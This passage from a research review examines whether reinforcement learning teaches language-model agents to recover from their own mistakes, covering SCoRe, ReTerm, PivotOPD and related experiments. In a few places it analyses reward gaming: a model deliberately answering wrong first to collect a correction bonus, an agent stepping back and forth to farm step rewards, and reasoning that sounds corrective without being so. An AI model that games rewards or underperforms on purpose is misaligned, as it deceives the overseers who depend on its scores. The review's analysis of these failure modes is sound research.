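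The trained models stayed ahead of the original models when the researchers kept the full turn limit and raised the number of attempts to as many as 128. If the original models could already solve the same tasks, only less often, enough attempts should have closed the gap, as happened in earlier work on models answering mathematics questions in a single response.

Zhai and colleagues also found a lasting gap in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained to answer questions by searching documents. On questions where the second search depends on what the first one finds, the trained model solved 81 of 100 within 64 attempts and the original solved 77. The evidence is weak, since the trained model solved only five questions that the original didn't, and missed one that the original solved. Unlike the agents in FrozenLake, these two models stopped benefiting from extra turns at the same point, after two searches.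 The questions require two searches and each came with only ten paragraphs to search, so the agents made few mistakes that extra turns could have fixed.

In another of their tests, both models wrote a final answer from the same search results, taken from successful attempts. When the search results came from the original model, the trained model scored 1.3 percentage points higher than the original, well within the noise of about 4 points. The test used only about 80 questions, but it agrees with the FrozenLake and DeepCoder-MT results that the two models perform about equally well when the history is sound.

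### How single steps became worse

Zhu and colleagues also tracked single actions throughout training. They fixed a set of 512 states, sampled eight actions at each state from successive checkpoints of the model, and averaged the scores. On DeepCoder-MT, the reward for whole attempts rose by 0.331 while the average score of a single action fell by 0.097. Single-action scores declined similarly on FrozenLake. The two changes developed together, so the weak results in ordinary states were not peculiar to the final checkpoint.

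An outcome reward doesn't penalise a mistake that the agent repairs, so as a model gets better at repairs, avoiding mistakes raises its reward less. This helps to explain why ordinary actions did not improve, but not why they became worse. They may have become worse because the 512 states came only from the original model's attempts, and the trained model encountered such states less often as its play changed.

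To compare the trained model's behaviour with the original's, the researchers took actions by each model on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and calculated how improbable those actions were under the original model. They used the negative log-likelihood, −log p, summed over an action's tokens, so a higher number means a less probable action. It averaged 12.20 for the trained model's actions and 10.25 for the original's, and the two distributions overlapped substantially. The original might therefore also have taken most of the trained model's individual actions.

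Then they compared whole attempts. For each response, they subtracted the original model's log-probability from the trained model's, and added up the differences over the attempt. The total reached about 228 for the trained model's successful attempts and 26 for the original model's. This gap remained when they compared attempts at the same task whose lengths were within 10% of each other, so length doesn't explain it.

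They suggest that reinforcement learning teaches a model to combine plausible steps reliably into a long, successful attempt. That is possible, but a log-likelihood total grows with every token. If the trained model gave each token only 1.1 times the probability that the original gave it, the total would reach 228 after about 2,400 tokens. The first calculation also uses only actions, while the second includes the reasoning before them, so a change in how the model writes its reasoning could account for much of the gap. The first result is the useful one for self-correction because it suggests that training made existing responses more frequent instead of adding new ones. However, it came from actions in general, not recoveries in particular.

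### Rewarding steps and varying the limit

Outcome rewards may neglect single actions, and scoring those actions helped in FrozenLake. Zhu and colleagues tried two methods: using the exact Q* values as step rewards, and GiGPO, which assigns credit to actions by comparing attempts that pass through the same state. Both made performance steadier across turn limits. GiGPO also made the trained 4-billion-parameter model better than the original in both ordinary and error states, so improving recovery doesn't have to worsen ordinary play.

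GiGPO's benefit in FrozenLake did not carry over well to other tasks. Attempts on a small grid keep returning to the same squares, but two attempts at a programming problem rarely produce the same program. On DeepCoder-MT at a quarter of the turn limit, GiGPO scored 28.8%, about the same as GRPO's 29.2% and below the original model's 34.0%. On BFCL at the same fraction of its limit, the original model, GRPO and GiGPO all scored between 2.5% and 4.2%, as did PPO, an older method that trains a second network to estimate how well an attempt is going. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, was also used to rate each action from 0 to 10, but its ratings did not provide consistently good step rewards across tasks. The gain in FrozenLake also varied with model size. For Qwen3-8B at a quarter of the limit, GiGPO scored 34.6% and the original model 34.0%.

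The paper's alternative, BudgetMix, keeps the outcome reward but varies the turn limit during training. For each task, it picks a limit at random from 10%, 20%, and so on up to 100% of the maximum, and tells the agent the limit. An attempt that runs out of turns gets no reward. Early mistakes are therefore more likely to make an attempt fail under a short limit, while a long limit leaves room to repair them.

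In FrozenLake, BudgetMix with GRPO raised Qwen3-4B's score from 28.7% to 37.6% at a quarter of the turn limit, and from 72.4% to 73.5% at the full limit. Averaged over four tasks, two model sizes and three training methods, the gain was 7.5 percentage points at a quarter of the limit and about 1 point at the full limit. Part of the gain at short limits may come from the models having already seen short limits in the prompt. But on the same 512 states, the quality of single actions also held steady or rose slightly during BudgetMix training. The models trained with BudgetMix also moved away from the original model's play, so unfamiliar states can't fully explain the decline under standard training. The fixed, generous turn limit probably contributed.

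### What better play after an error can mean

The best next move in FrozenLake depends on where the agent is and how many turns remain, not on how it got there. An agent can therefore play perfectly after a wrong move without any sign of having recognised it, just by finding the way from its current square. So the 65.7% figure could come from something other than error detection.

Greater persistence could explain part of the difference in success rates from error states. An agent that keeps trying until its turns run out will succeed more often, even if each attempt at repair is no better. Persistence can't explain why the trained model's next action was better, or why it fixed more of the failed tool calls, because each model had only one action in those tests.

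Familiarity with messy states is harder to exclude as an explanation. After training on many of its own failed attempts, including half-working programs and detours, the model may act better from such states in general. For example, an agent that navigates well from unusual positions on a grid would do well after an injected error moved it to one, but it would do equally well if it had started there.

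Third, the trained model may be less affected by errors in its history. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked models to look up numbers in a list and keep a running total over many turns. They rewrote the earlier turns to contain a chosen proportion of wrong answers. Models, including very large ones, made more new errors when the history contained more errors. An error-free history of the same number of turns reduced accuracy much less, so length was not the main cause. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) also checks the effect of length by comparing the inserted text with irrelevant text that is at least as long.

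Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model updated the total correctly from its previous value, even if that value was wrong. A model could therefore score perfectly while carrying a wrong total to the end, without having detected or repaired the error.

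A FrozenLake experiment could test whether the trained model's advantage depends on the error itself. Researchers would take a square that the agent reached after an injected wrong move, then write a second history that reaches the same square without a wrong move, with the same length and the same number of turns left. The models from before and after reinforcement learning would both act from each history. If the trained model's advantage were the same in both, it would come from better navigation or familiarity with such positions. If the advantage appeared only after the wrong move, the error itself would matter. Even then, FrozenLake couldn't show whether the model detected the error or was just undisturbed by it, because the best move is the same either way. Separating the two requires a task where the right repair depends on what went wrong, such as programming.

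The ordinary states that Zhu and colleagues tested are not a full substitute for this control. They are a separate sample, so they may differ from the error states in difficulty as well as in whether a mistake has just occurred, and some of them followed the models' own mistakes. A closer match for DeepCoder-MT would be the same program just before Qwen3-1.7B damaged it. *AndroidFlux* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones, similarly compares the error state with the state one step before the agent's first error, which it treats as the closest match.

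Injected errors also leave out the reason an agent went wrong. A random move in a maze probably looks wrong to the model that inherits it, but an agent's own mistake looked right when the agent chose it, and the misreading that caused it may persist into the next turn. The agent may also have written several lines of reasoning to justify the mistake. Zhu and colleagues describe their error states as proxies. They could calculate the value of every FrozenLake move, so they could have picked out the agents' own bad moves and tested recovery from those.

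The tool-call test partly fills this gap, but results are less favourable for errors that other agents made themselves. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-8B with Reinforce++, another reinforcement learning method, reduced its execution errors but left the share of errors it recovered from largely unchanged.

### Whether longer answers explain better recovery

Lin, Fang and Yan (2026), in *Steepest Paths First*, included the matched control that the agent study lacks, but they tested single answers to mathematics problems. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, using GRPO with rewards for correct final answers. Their prompt suppresses the model's usual long reasoning, and responses grew from under 600 tokens to well over 2,000 during training. A longer response has more room to recheck a step, so length alone might explain better recovery.

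The researchers prepared 193 pairs of partial solutions. Both solutions in a pair stopped at the same equation, but one had a single digit changed in its last step. The models then continued from each. To measure the effect of response length without reinforcement learning, the researchers adjusted the original model's weights along a single direction, which they found without using any correct answers or rewards. This made its responses to ordinary problems about four times as long.

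| Model | Correct after a sound opening | Correct after a changed digit | Average continuation after a changed digit (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.4% | 8.8% | 294 |
| Original, lengthened | 44.8% | 17.9% | 891 |
| Original, lengthened twice as strongly | 21.4% | 7.3% | 1,703 |
| After reinforcement learning, run A | 57.5% | 48.7% | 1,290 |
| After reinforcement learning, run C | 58.3% | 53.8% | 958 |

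Run C wrote only slightly more than the lengthened model but recovered three times as often, so extra length explains some of the improvement but not most of it. In a separate evaluation of all three training runs, recovery rates ranged from 42.9% to 52.6%.

Training also raised accuracy from sound openings, by about 18 percentage points, so part of the gain after a changed digit comes from better mathematics. But the changed digit lowered accuracy by 30.6 points in the original model, compared with 8.8 in run A and 4.5 in run C. Better mathematics alone is unlikely to explain a reduction this large.

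Training's effect on length and its other effects also appear to reinforce each other. Lin and colleagues split the change in the model's weights after 40 training steps into a small part that mainly controls length and format, and the remainder. In run A, the first part alone raised the recovery rate from the original model's 8.8% to 17.7%, and the second alone raised it to 14.9%. Adding those gains would give 23.8%, but the two parts together gave 29.3%, possibly because a model needs both enough space to make a repair and the ability to make it.

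The researchers then checked whether the trained model was taking a shortcut, either by using stock phrases about rewriting a step or by ignoring the partial solution and starting again. Among continuations with no explicit rewriting phrase, recovery still rose from 7.8% to between 40.1% and 46.1%. In run C, such phrases appeared in 20.5% of continuations after a sound opening and 34.6% after a changed digit, so the trained model often used them even when nothing was wrong. Depending on the run, between 44.3% and 55.0% of recoveries mentioned the changed digit within their first 500 characters, which is good evidence that the model was responding to the error in many cases.

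The model explicitly announced a restart in only 0.9% to 3.3% of recoveries, but a model can redo work without saying so. In run A, correct continuations averaged 768 tokens after a sound opening and 1,028 after a changed digit, while correct solutions from scratch averaged 1,225. The model therefore probably redid part of the calculation in some cases, which could be a sensible way to repair it.

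This is stronger evidence of a response to errors than the FrozenLake result, but it concerns a much simpler kind of error. The wrong digit was in the last line of text the model received, and the model could detect it by recalculating that line. An agent may have to connect an unexpected screen with an action it took ten turns earlier, and then undo that action.

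## Training experiments that vary the rewards and the examples

Comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning can show that its responses to errors changed, but not which part of the training changed them. Researchers can learn more by changing the reward or the examples and training again. An ordinary outcome reward can teach an agent to correct its mistakes, but the signal is weak, and many of these experiments respond to that problem.

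### How an outcome reward can teach a repair

GRPO's comparison of attempts at the same task gives each attempt a number called its advantage. For a group of G attempts, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, a study of agents trained over several turns, give the advantage of attempt i as

A_i = (R_i − mean(R_1, …, R_G)) / std(R_1, …, R_G)

where R is the reward and std is the standard deviation. Every token the agent wrote in that attempt gets the same advantage. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely.

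Suppose a group of eight attempts contains two clean successes, one success after a repaired error, and five failures. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484. Each success gets (1 − 0.375)/0.484, or about +1.29, and each failure gets about −0.77. The repaired attempt gets the same +1.29 as the clean ones, and that value applies to both its mistake and its repair.

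The failed attempts can help training distinguish the mistake from its repair. If three of them contain the same mistake without the repair, the mistake's advantages add up to 1.29 − 3 × 0.77, or about −1.0, while the repair's stays at +1.29. Training then makes the mistake rarer and the repair more common. But if the other attempts failed for different reasons, nothing offsets the mistake's +1.29. An outcome reward therefore teaches correction best when a model makes the same mistake often and repairs it only sometimes.

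Many groups contain no repaired error to reinforce. If a share p of attempts contain one, a group of G attempts includes at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^G. With p at 5% and G at 8, this is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%, so about two-thirds of groups have none. The share of groups with a repair is lower if repairs cluster in certain tasks. If half the tasks produced them in 10% of attempts and the other half never did, only 28% of groups would contain one. When all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

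*PIVOTOPD* (He, Chang and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar result for a single choice. If a model takes the right recovery action with probability p, the expected push towards that action in one update is p(w − w̄), where w is the action's advantage and w̄ is the average advantage over the actions the model might have taken at that point. A recovery action with a probability of 1 in 1,000 gets about a hundredth of the push it would get at 1 in 10. Outcome rewards therefore do little for a recovery action the model almost never tries, though they can strengthen one it already takes fairly often.

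### Teaching correction by example

Developers could instead show the model examples of successful correction. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tested this at Google DeepMind with Gemini 1.5 Flash. They had the model answer a mathematics problem, then told it that its solution might contain an error and that it should correct any it found. They did not tell it whether the first answer was right.

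The researchers made two sets of training examples from the model's own answers. One contained real corrections, in which the model had turned a wrong answer into a right one, and the other contained artificial corrections, which paired a wrong answer with a separate right answer to the same problem. They also tried adding pairs in which both answers were right, to teach the model not to change right answers to wrong ones. The table gives percentages of the 500 test problems, and its last row shows SCoRe, the reinforcement learning method they developed afterwards.

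| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong changed to right | Right changed to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Real corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| Real corrections and right-to-right pairs | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Artificial corrections | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Artificial corrections and right-to-right pairs | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
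| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

None of the example sets raised the share of problems fixed by more than 0.8 percentage points. The sets that helped did so mostly by making the model turn fewer right answers into wrong ones, and one set taught it never to change whether an answer was correct. Kumar and colleagues call this pattern "behaviour collapse", in which the model learns to give its best first answer and then change little or nothing.

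They also found that the errors in the examples differed from the model's later errors. As the model trained on artificial corrections, it became better at correcting first answers collected from the original model, but worse at correcting its own new ones. The same thing happened in programming with Gemini 1.0 Pro. Training on artificial corrections raised its score at repairing another model's faulty programs from 47.3% to 59.8%, but on its own programs, its second attempts scored 1.8 points lower than its first.

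The examples may not have included the right errors. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tested this possibility on four-digit multiplication and 4×4 Sudoku with three small open models (Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B). In a fifth of the worked solutions used for training, they inserted between one and four wrong steps, each followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the right step. They trained the models to produce the acknowledgement and the correction but not the wrong step.

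They designed the artificial multiplication errors to resemble errors that models make, such as a forgotten carry. To check the match, they collected 100 real errors from each model and drew 10,000 artificial ones for each. Between 95% and 99% of the real errors appeared digit for digit among the artificial ones.

The training worked on artificial errors but often failed on real ones. In Sudoku, Qwen acknowledged 94% of artificial errors and 8% of real ones. In multiplication, Gemma acknowledged 83% of artificial errors and 20% of real ones. Qwen acknowledged 78% of real multiplication errors but corrected only 40%, compared with 99% of artificial ones. It repeated the original mistake in a quarter of the cases where it failed to correct a real error. Final accuracy rose by less than 5 points in multiplication. In Sudoku it rose by about 10 points for Qwen and Llama and not at all for Gemma.

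Wu and colleagues attribute this to the difference between artificial errors and the model's own (on-policy) errors. They argue that a model's own errors depend on context, so it isn't enough for the training data to contain the same wrong digits somewhere. They suggest that reinforcement learning has worked better because it trains on the model's own errors.

That explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by training on real errors or by running reinforcement learning on the same tasks. Real errors may also be harder to correct whatever the training. An artificial error is usually in a step that the model can do correctly, so redoing the step reveals the error. When the model redoes a step that it got wrong itself, it may well get the same wrong result. The scoring was also strict, counting an acknowledgement only if it came immediately after the error.

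### A bonus for turning wrong answers into right ones

Reinforcement learning addresses the mismatch because the model trains on its current mistakes, but it doesn't necessarily prevent the collapse. When Kumar and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward for the second answer, accuracy rose on both answers, but the gap between them stayed the same and the model changed its answer less and less often. A model can earn full reward on the training problems either by correcting a wrong first answer or by getting the first answer right and repeating it, and this model learned to do the latter.

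SCoRe makes that strategy less attractive in two stages. In the first, the model gets a reward only for its second answer, and a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. It can't earn more by improving the first answer, so it has to make better use of the second. In the second stage, training rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second answer's reward:

bonus = α(r₂ − r₁)

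Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a constant, ideally greater than 1. The reward for the second answer is therefore 1 + α if it corrects a wrong first answer, 1 if both answers are right, 0 if both are wrong, and −α if it replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

After SCoRe training, revising raised the model's accuracy on the mathematics problems by 4.4 points, whereas before training it had lowered accuracy by 11.2. Most of this 15.6-point improvement came from leaving right answers alone. Across the 500 problems, the trained model changed 7 right answers to wrong ones, compared with 79 before training, and fixed 29 wrong answers, compared with 23. It also had fewer wrong answers to fix, so the share it fixed rose modestly, from 9.7% to 14.5%.

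The programming results are better evidence of repair. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the share of wrong programs that the model fixed rose from about 17% to 32%. It fixed 25 wrong programs instead of 13 and broke 5 correct ones instead of 8. The model saw no test results between attempts.

If α is greater than 1, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns more total reward than two right answers, so a model could exploit the bonus by getting the first answer wrong on purpose. The results show little sign of this. On the mathematics problems, the first answer was right 60.0% of the time with or without the bonus. On HumanEval, first-attempt accuracy was 53.7% before training and 52.4% after, a difference of two programs.

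The gain from revising was 4.4 points with both the bonus and the first stage, 2.6 without the bonus, and 2.2 without the first stage. Each drop is about ten problems, so neither precisely measures what that component adds. The gain fell to 0.2 when training left out first answers freshly sampled from the model itself, which supports the idea that a model needs to practise on its current mistakes.

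SCoRe's corrections also raised accuracy more than the same number of separate solutions did, so extra computing alone does not explain the benefit. With a budget of 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote over separate solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while using half the budget for first answers and half for corrections raised it by 10.5 points.

An agent's situation differs from that of the model in SCoRe, which is told when to look for an error and can write a new solution from scratch, so a wrong first answer does no lasting damage. But that model gets no error message or unexpected screen to help it find the mistake. The collapse may also be less of a danger for agents. Repeating a right answer earns full reward, but an agent that has just made a mistake usually can't succeed by ignoring it. That could help explain why training with only an outcome reward improved how Zhu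 and colleagues' agents acted after errors, though the two experiments differ in many other ways.

### What outcome rewards did to agents' reasoning

The agents in RAGEN did not become more reflective. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on three simple tasks, with a reward for success and a small penalty for badly formatted output. In Sokoban, the agent pushes boxes around a grid and can't always undo a bad push. In their version of FrozenLake, also played on a grid, the agent sometimes slips when it moves. The third task was a one-turn choice between two gambles. In the two grid tasks, the agent had up to five turns and wrote out its reasoning before acting.

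Over 200 training steps in Sokoban, the average length of the agents' written reasoning fell from 307 tokens to 90. Agents trained without written reasoning did about as well, solving 20.7% of puzzles compared with 21.5% for agents trained with it. The researchers also found attempts in which the reasoning was incoherent or described things that weren't there, yet the agent earned a high reward because its actions happened to work and the reward depended only on the outcome.

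Training often collapsed as well. In the gambling task, the agent's varied early reasoning was replaced by a few fixed phrases, which Wang and colleagues call the Echo Trap. Beforehand, as a warning sign, attempts at the same task began to receive nearly identical rewards, which leaves GRPO little to learn from. Training only on the tasks with the most varied rewards delayed the collapse or prevented it. In FrozenLake with PPO, discarding the quarter of tasks with the least varied rewards extended stable training from 100 steps to 140, and discarding half prevented the collapse.

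Wang and colleagues' agents wrote shorter reasoning as they trained, whereas DeepSeek's R1-Zero wrote longer responses. This is evidence against the idea that practice over many turns is enough to make an agent reason more about its mistakes. It doesn't prove that the agents became worse at repair, because Wang and colleagues did not count corrections, and an agent can repair a mistake without writing about it. Their model was also very small, and most of its attempts at Sokoban still failed after training.

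### Starting reinforcement learning from failures

If repairs are too rare in ordinary attempts, developers can start some attempts just after a failure. In October 2026, Xie, Feng and colleagues did this in *ReTerm* with Qwen3.5-9B on tasks done by typing commands in a terminal.

The researchers first trained the model on examples of recovery from failure. The original model attempted the tasks, and whenever it failed, they saved the state of the machine and the history of the attempt. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, continued from that point after being told that the attempt had failed but not why. The researchers kept about 10,000 of its successful recoveries and used 6,000 for supervised fine-tuning, so each example contained a real failure by the smaller model and a repair by the stronger one.

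In the reinforcement learning that followed, each update used eight groups of ordinary attempts and two groups of recovery attempts, with 16 attempts per group. All the attempts in a recovery group started from the same saved failure, which came from a recent version of the model being trained. The model was rewarded for completing the task.

This arrangement avoids the problem in the eight-attempt example. Every attempt in a recovery group starts from a history that already contains the original mistake, so training doesn't reinforce that mistake. The advantages reflect differences between responses to the same failure. The agent gains nothing by failing on purpose, because a failed ordinary attempt still earns no reward.

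On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the original model solved 20.2% of tasks, and fine-tuning on recoveries raised this to 25.8%. Standard GRPO reached 28.0%, and GRPO with recovery groups reached 34.8%. The benchmark has 89 tasks, so the two GRPO results differ by only about six tasks, and all the results are from single attempts.

Xie and colleagues also used a language model, with manual checks, to judge whether agents recovered from five kinds of error on these tasks. The agent trained with recovery groups had the highest recovery rate for every kind, but its rate exceeded 32% only for mistakes in using terminal commands. Each agent was judged on its own errors, so some of the difference may be because this agent's errors were easier to recover from.

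In one of their case studies, an agent fitted its repair to the error. The task was to start a virtual machine that accepted connections on port 2222, but an earlier launch was still using the port. Both agents started from this state. The agent trained with standard GRPO kept changing the processor and network options without freeing the port, while the agent trained with recovery groups found the process holding the port, stopped it and restarted the machine successfully. The researchers chose five such cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often such repairs happen.

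The recovery attempts also began with a message telling the agent that its previous attempt had failed. The agent could therefore learn from them how to diagnose and repair a failure, but not how to notice one unprompted. It could learn that only from its ordinary attempts.

*Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026), an earlier method, gives the agent even more help. A language model compares the agent's faulty tool call with the correct call and writes an error message for the agent. A message written with knowledge of the answer could be more useful than a real one. If so, the agent would be practising on easier problems than it will meet later.

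### A teacher's corrections of the agent's own mistakes

Imitation leaves an agent unprepared for its own mistakes, and this does more harm in longer tasks. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of going wrong on each turn and, once it does, gets every later turn wrong. Over 50 turns, it would average about 11 wrong turns, compared with 0.5 if it could recover immediately.

Dataset Aggregation (DAgger), an older method from robotics and control, addresses this by having a teacher name the right action in the situations the student reaches. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to agents that fix software. Within an attempt, control switched at random between the student and the teacher, and the student acted more often as training went on. The student learned to imitate the teacher's choice at every turn, including those after its own mistakes.

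With Qwen3-8B as the student, this raised the share of real software problems solved on SWE-bench Verified from 7.7% to 29.8%. Imitating the teacher's own attempts reached 23.4%. GRPO reached 8.2%, but it trained on only 293 tasks, while the other methods had 2,338 available. Li and colleagues measured how many tasks the student completed, not how often it recovered from mistakes, so the advantage over ordinary imitation could come partly from making fewer mistakes.

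In a related method, the student starts an attempt and a stronger model takes over partway and finishes it. Lauffer, in *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, reports that training the student on both parts gave worse results than training it only on the stronger model's part, even though the researchers had kept only attempts that passed every test. Training on attempts made entirely by the student often did harm too. Those attempts contained habits such as repeating actions or reading files unnecessarily. Keeping only attempts that passed the tests did not filter out these habits, and an outcome reward has the same weakness.

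He et al. measured recovery directly in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks such as heating an egg. In ALFWorld, a program can calculate the shortest way to finish a task from any state. They defined a pivotal mistake as an action that lengthens this path or makes the task impossible. Qwen3-8B failed 111 of 140 tasks, and 72 of these failures contained a pivotal mistake.

Most of the mistakes were repairable. When the model continued on its own after its first pivotal mistake, it succeeded 8% of the time. When the researchers left the mistake in place but chose the best action for the model on each of the next two turns, it succeeded 58% of the time, almost as often as when they prevented the mistake (59%).

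They then trained the model by standard on-policy distillation, in which a student makes attempts and a teacher scores every token the student writes. The teacher was a copy of the student with extra advice in its prompt. This lowered the failure rate from 79% to 56%, but failures involving a pivotal mistake barely fell, from 51% to 49% of tasks. The median probability of repeating the original mistake dropped from 0.999 to less than 0.00001, but the model did not learn what to do instead, and the probability of the best action at those points never reached 1%.

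PivotOPD adds two kinds of correction to reinforcement learning. A larger model reads each attempt, picks out likely mistakes and names a better action for each. It also names the next action to take after the mistake, for up to two turns in ALFWorld. A copy of the model being trained (the student) sees the named action as a hint and writes the reasoning that leads to it. The student then learns to produce the same response without the hint. An outcome reward only weakly reinforces rare actions, and PivotOPD avoids this problem by training the student on responses it would rarely have produced by itself.

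To compare the methods, He and colleagues started each model just after each of the 72 pivotal mistakes and had it attempt the rest of the task eight times. They counted an attempt as a recovery if the model completed the task in the remaining turns.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Recovery rate | Mistakes with more recoveries than before training | With fewer | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | – | – | – |
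| Standard distillation | 20.3% | 20 | 4 | 48 |
| PivotOPD, prevention only | 45.8% | 47 | 6 | 19 |
| PivotOPD, prevention and recovery | 72.7% | 60 | 0 | 12 |

In one case, the agent had picked up a tomato instead of an egg. The original model put the tomato in the microwave and never found the egg, while the model trained with PivotOPD put the tomato aside and went to get the egg.

All 72 mistakes came from attempts that the original model failed, which excludes mistakes it made and then repaired, so 8.3% understates how often it recovers in general. The trained models also continued from the original model's mistakes, not their own. The comparison doesn't include a model trained with an outcome reward alone, so it can't show how much PivotOPD improves on such a model.

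Better recovery did not always raise overall success much, and it is less useful to an agent that makes fewer mistakes. In a separate test with the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the version trained only to prevent mistakes completed 72.5% of ALFWorld tasks, and the full version completed 73.7%.

### Which gains count as emergence

Here, a behaviour emerges from training if the developers neither rewarded it directly nor showed the model examples of it. Two models can therefore show similar improvements in recovering from errors even if the behaviour emerged in only one of them.

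| Training signal | What it rewards | How a model could game it | Whether a gain in correction is emergent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | Success, with or without mistakes along the way | Exploit a weak final check | Yes, if earlier examples and prompts did not teach correction |
| Step reward | Turns that score well under a rule or judge | Undo progress and repeat it, or write text that sounds corrective | Yes, if the score measures only progress on the task |
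| Correction bonus | Changing a wrong answer to a right one | Get the first answer wrong on purpose | No |
| Teacher corrections | Doing what the teacher would do after a mistake | Copy the teacher's usual recovery without diagnosing the error | No |

An agent can game a step reward that doesn't penalize backward steps. If it earns a point for every move toward the goal and loses nothing for moving away, it can step back and forth forever, collecting a point each time it "recovers". If it loses a point for moving away, the loop earns nothing. Zhu and colleagues used exact move values as step rewards in FrozenLake. These values measure progress and don't specifically reward correction, so better recovery under such a reward could still be emergent. If a judge instead awarded points for admitting mistakes, the reward would train the behaviour directly.

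SCoRe's model learned entirely from its own answers, but its gains are not emergent, because it was instructed to correct its answers and received a bonus reward for doing so. PivotOPD's gains are not emergent either, because a larger model specifies the repairs.

ReTerm is harder to classify because its agent is trained on 6,000 recoveries by a stronger model before reinforcement learning begins. The reinforcement learning then rewards only completed tasks and leaves the agent to work out how to recover. Xie and colleagues could separate the two effects by running the same reinforcement learning on the original Qwen3.5-9B, without the examples. If that model also learned to find the process blocking the port, the behavior would be attributable to the reward.

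## Training experiments with vision-language agents

An agent that works from images has to see that something went wrong, often from a view that shows only part of its surroundings, whereas an agent working in a terminal can read what happened, and error messages often identify the fault. *VAGEN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats image-based tasks as partially observable, meaning that the agent gets incomplete, noisy observations and has to estimate the true state of its environment before it can choose well.

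This makes a failed correction harder to interpret. The agent may have missed the mistake, seen it but drawn the wrong conclusion, or known what to do and done it badly.

### Perception as a limit on correction

All three kinds of failure occur in practice. Ding, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation*, asked a model for the lowest yard line visible in a photograph of a football field. It answered 1, which doesn't appear in the picture, so its perception failed. Another question asked how many years on a line chart had a value over 4%. The model read the 2010 value correctly as 4.1%, but its reasoning failed when it decided that this was not over 4, and it got the same wrong total when it recounted. Action can fail in pointing tasks. Tang, Yin and Durrett (2026), in *Visually Grounded Self-Reflection for Vision-Language Models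 via Reinforcement Learning*, note that finding the tallest bar in a chart is easy, but models often get its pixel coordinates wrong.

Two experiments suggest how much an agent's success depends on perception. In *GTR*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) removed the text descriptions that usually accompany the images in ALFWorld, the household simulation. A fine-tuned LLaVA model completed 6% of tasks, compared with 18% in earlier work that included the text. The comparison is rough because Wei, Yang and colleagues also added the agent's past actions to its input.

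Lai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mini-o3*, varied the resolution of the images given to an agent that searches large photographs for small details. Lowering the image cap from 2 million to 0.5 million pixels reduced the agent's accuracy on the hardest questions from 48.0% to 36.4%, even though it took more turns on average (8.0 instead of 6.5).

### Building corrections out of existing attempts

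Reinforcement learning can only strengthen corrections that occur, and a group of attempts can easily contain none, as calculated in the previous section. In February 2026, Ding and colleagues measured how rare corrections are in vision-language models. They studied correction within one response, in which the model answers, writes a marker and answers again without receiving a new image or feedback. The results therefore don't show how an agent responds to the consequences of its actions.

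The researchers first added a word to finished responses from Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which its developers had already trained to reason, to prompt the model to re-examine them. The table gives percentages of all questions.

| Added word | Right before | Right after | Wrong changed to right | Right changed to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait" | 79.8 | 79.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| "Alternatively" | 79.8 | 79.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

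"Wait" led the model to fix about 1.5% of its wrong answers. These figures exclude mistakes it caught before giving its first answer. When the researchers ran reinforcement learning with a prompt that encouraged correction, the share of responses that turned a wrong answer into a right one stayed below 1%.

The Octopus method creates more examples of self-correction by recombining a model's attempts. The model attempts a question eight times, each time giving a first and a second answer with full reasoning. Suppose that four attempts are right both times and four are wrong both times, so none contains a correction. Pairing each of the four wrong first answers with each of the four right second answers gives 16 corrections without generating any new text. Octopus keeps the eight original attempts and adds eight recombined ones, chosen so that half of the combined set ends in a right answer.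 It prefers pairs that go from wrong to right. If all eight original attempts fail, the method can't help because it has no right answers to pair.

The model wrote each recombined second answer after a different first answer. Training therefore rewards a good fresh solution that follows a mistake, whether or not it addresses that mistake. The prompt also includes an instruction to start again from scratch. The trained model sometimes identifies its error, although recombination does little to encourage this. In the chart example, it writes in its second answer that it had missed 2010.

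Before reinforcement learning, Ding and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct on 10,000 examples of the two-answer format. The model itself wrote the first answers, and a larger model that was shown the correct answer wrote the second ones. The model learned the format but hardly learned to correct itself. In a later trial with an ordinary outcome reward and no recombination, the answers before and after the marker were almost equally accurate throughout training.

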